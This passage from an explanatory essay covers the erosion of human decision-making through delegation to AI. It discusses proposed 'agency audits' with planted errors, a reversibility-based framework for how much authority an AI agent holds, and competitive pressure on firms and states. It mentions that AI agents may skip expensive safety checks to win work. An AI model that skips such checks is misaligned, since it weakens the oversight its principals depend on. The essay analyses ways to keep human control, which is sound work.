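A principal may also need warning that it is losing control. Developers and governments already assess whether a new AI model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but Moon and Boudreaux point out that no widely accepted measure exists for the loss of human decision-making. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux describes plans for "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model affects human decisions. He wants to track the warning signs described earlier, which are overrides, time to decide and the breadth of the system's remit, and he cares more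 about the trend than any single reading.

An auditor could make the override rate easier to interpret by planting errors. Suppose an insurer's reviewers overturn 3% of the system's decisions one year and 1% the next. If they also caught 60 of 100 planted errors in the first year but only 20 of 100 in the second, the drop in overrides is more likely due to inattention than to a better system. The other two indicators, time per review and the scope of the system's authority, are simpler to record. A reviewer who has to approve 400 claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and a list of the decisions the system may make without approval will show whether its authority is growing.

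RAND is still developing the audits, so there is no evidence yet that they work. They would require staff time and access to working systems, and companies may not want outsiders to publish the results. An audit, like the Congressional Budget Office's estimates, would have no effect unless somebody acted on it. It could also easily miss agenda control, because none of the three indicators records which options the system left out.

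### Reversible tasks and reversible authority

Tomašev and colleagues use reversibility to decide how much freedom an AI agent should have. If an agent fails at a reversible task, their framework may give the task to another agent. If the agent fails at an important task with permanent effects, the framework stops it immediately or calls a human. Agents can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work but need specific ones for high-stakes work.

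Delegating only tasks whose results can be undone is a sensible way to limit damage from individual mistakes, but it does not keep the authority itself reversible. An insurer can delete any letter its AI system drafts, but after ten years it may have nobody left who can write to a policyholder about a disputed claim. Conversely, the insurer may be unable to recover a payment the system makes to a fraudster, but it can withdraw the system's power to make payments that same afternoon.

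The two kinds of reversibility can conflict. Under the framework, people would delegate routine, low-risk tasks first and supervise them least. Tomašev and colleagues observe that beginners build expertise through such narrow, repetitive work, and that experts need it to stay ready for emergencies. A company that delegated each task according to the harm from a single mistake could therefore lose the skills it needed to take the work back, even though each step had looked safe.

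### Competitors who skip the cost

The main objection to the conditional view is that principals who pay for these arrangements will lose business to those who don't. If practice claims, spare suppliers and audits add £5 to a £500 policy, customers who choose on price will go to an insurer that doesn't use them. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same pressure among AI agents, which may skip expensive safety checks to win work. They propose "safety floors", which are checks that nobody may skip for certain tasks, such as financial transactions.

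Governments already impose costs of this kind on whole industries. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to make and test exit plans for computing services that support critical functions. The firms must also identify how they would move the work to another supplier or back in house. Since 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots in simulators for emergencies that include flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. No American airline can undercut another by skipping this training. British nuclear operators likewise cannot save money by dismissing everyone who understands their contractors' work.

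These rules show that such precautions can survive competition, but they may preserve less than they seem to. A firm can pass an inspection with a well-written exit plan that its staff could not carry out. Regulators have to understand the work well enough to notice, and they may be losing the same skills. In aviation, decades of accident investigations helped persuade legislators that the training was worth its cost, but a gradual loss of claims handlers causes no comparable accidents to investigate.

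Competition between states is harder to deal with, because no regulator can require all of them to keep delegation reversible. A government that kept soldiers practising work its AI systems did faster would have to trust its rivals to do the same, or accept some disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is therefore more persuasive for automated defence than for insurers. A government could still keep a second supplier for its military AI without slowing its forces, since both suppliers' systems would be in use.
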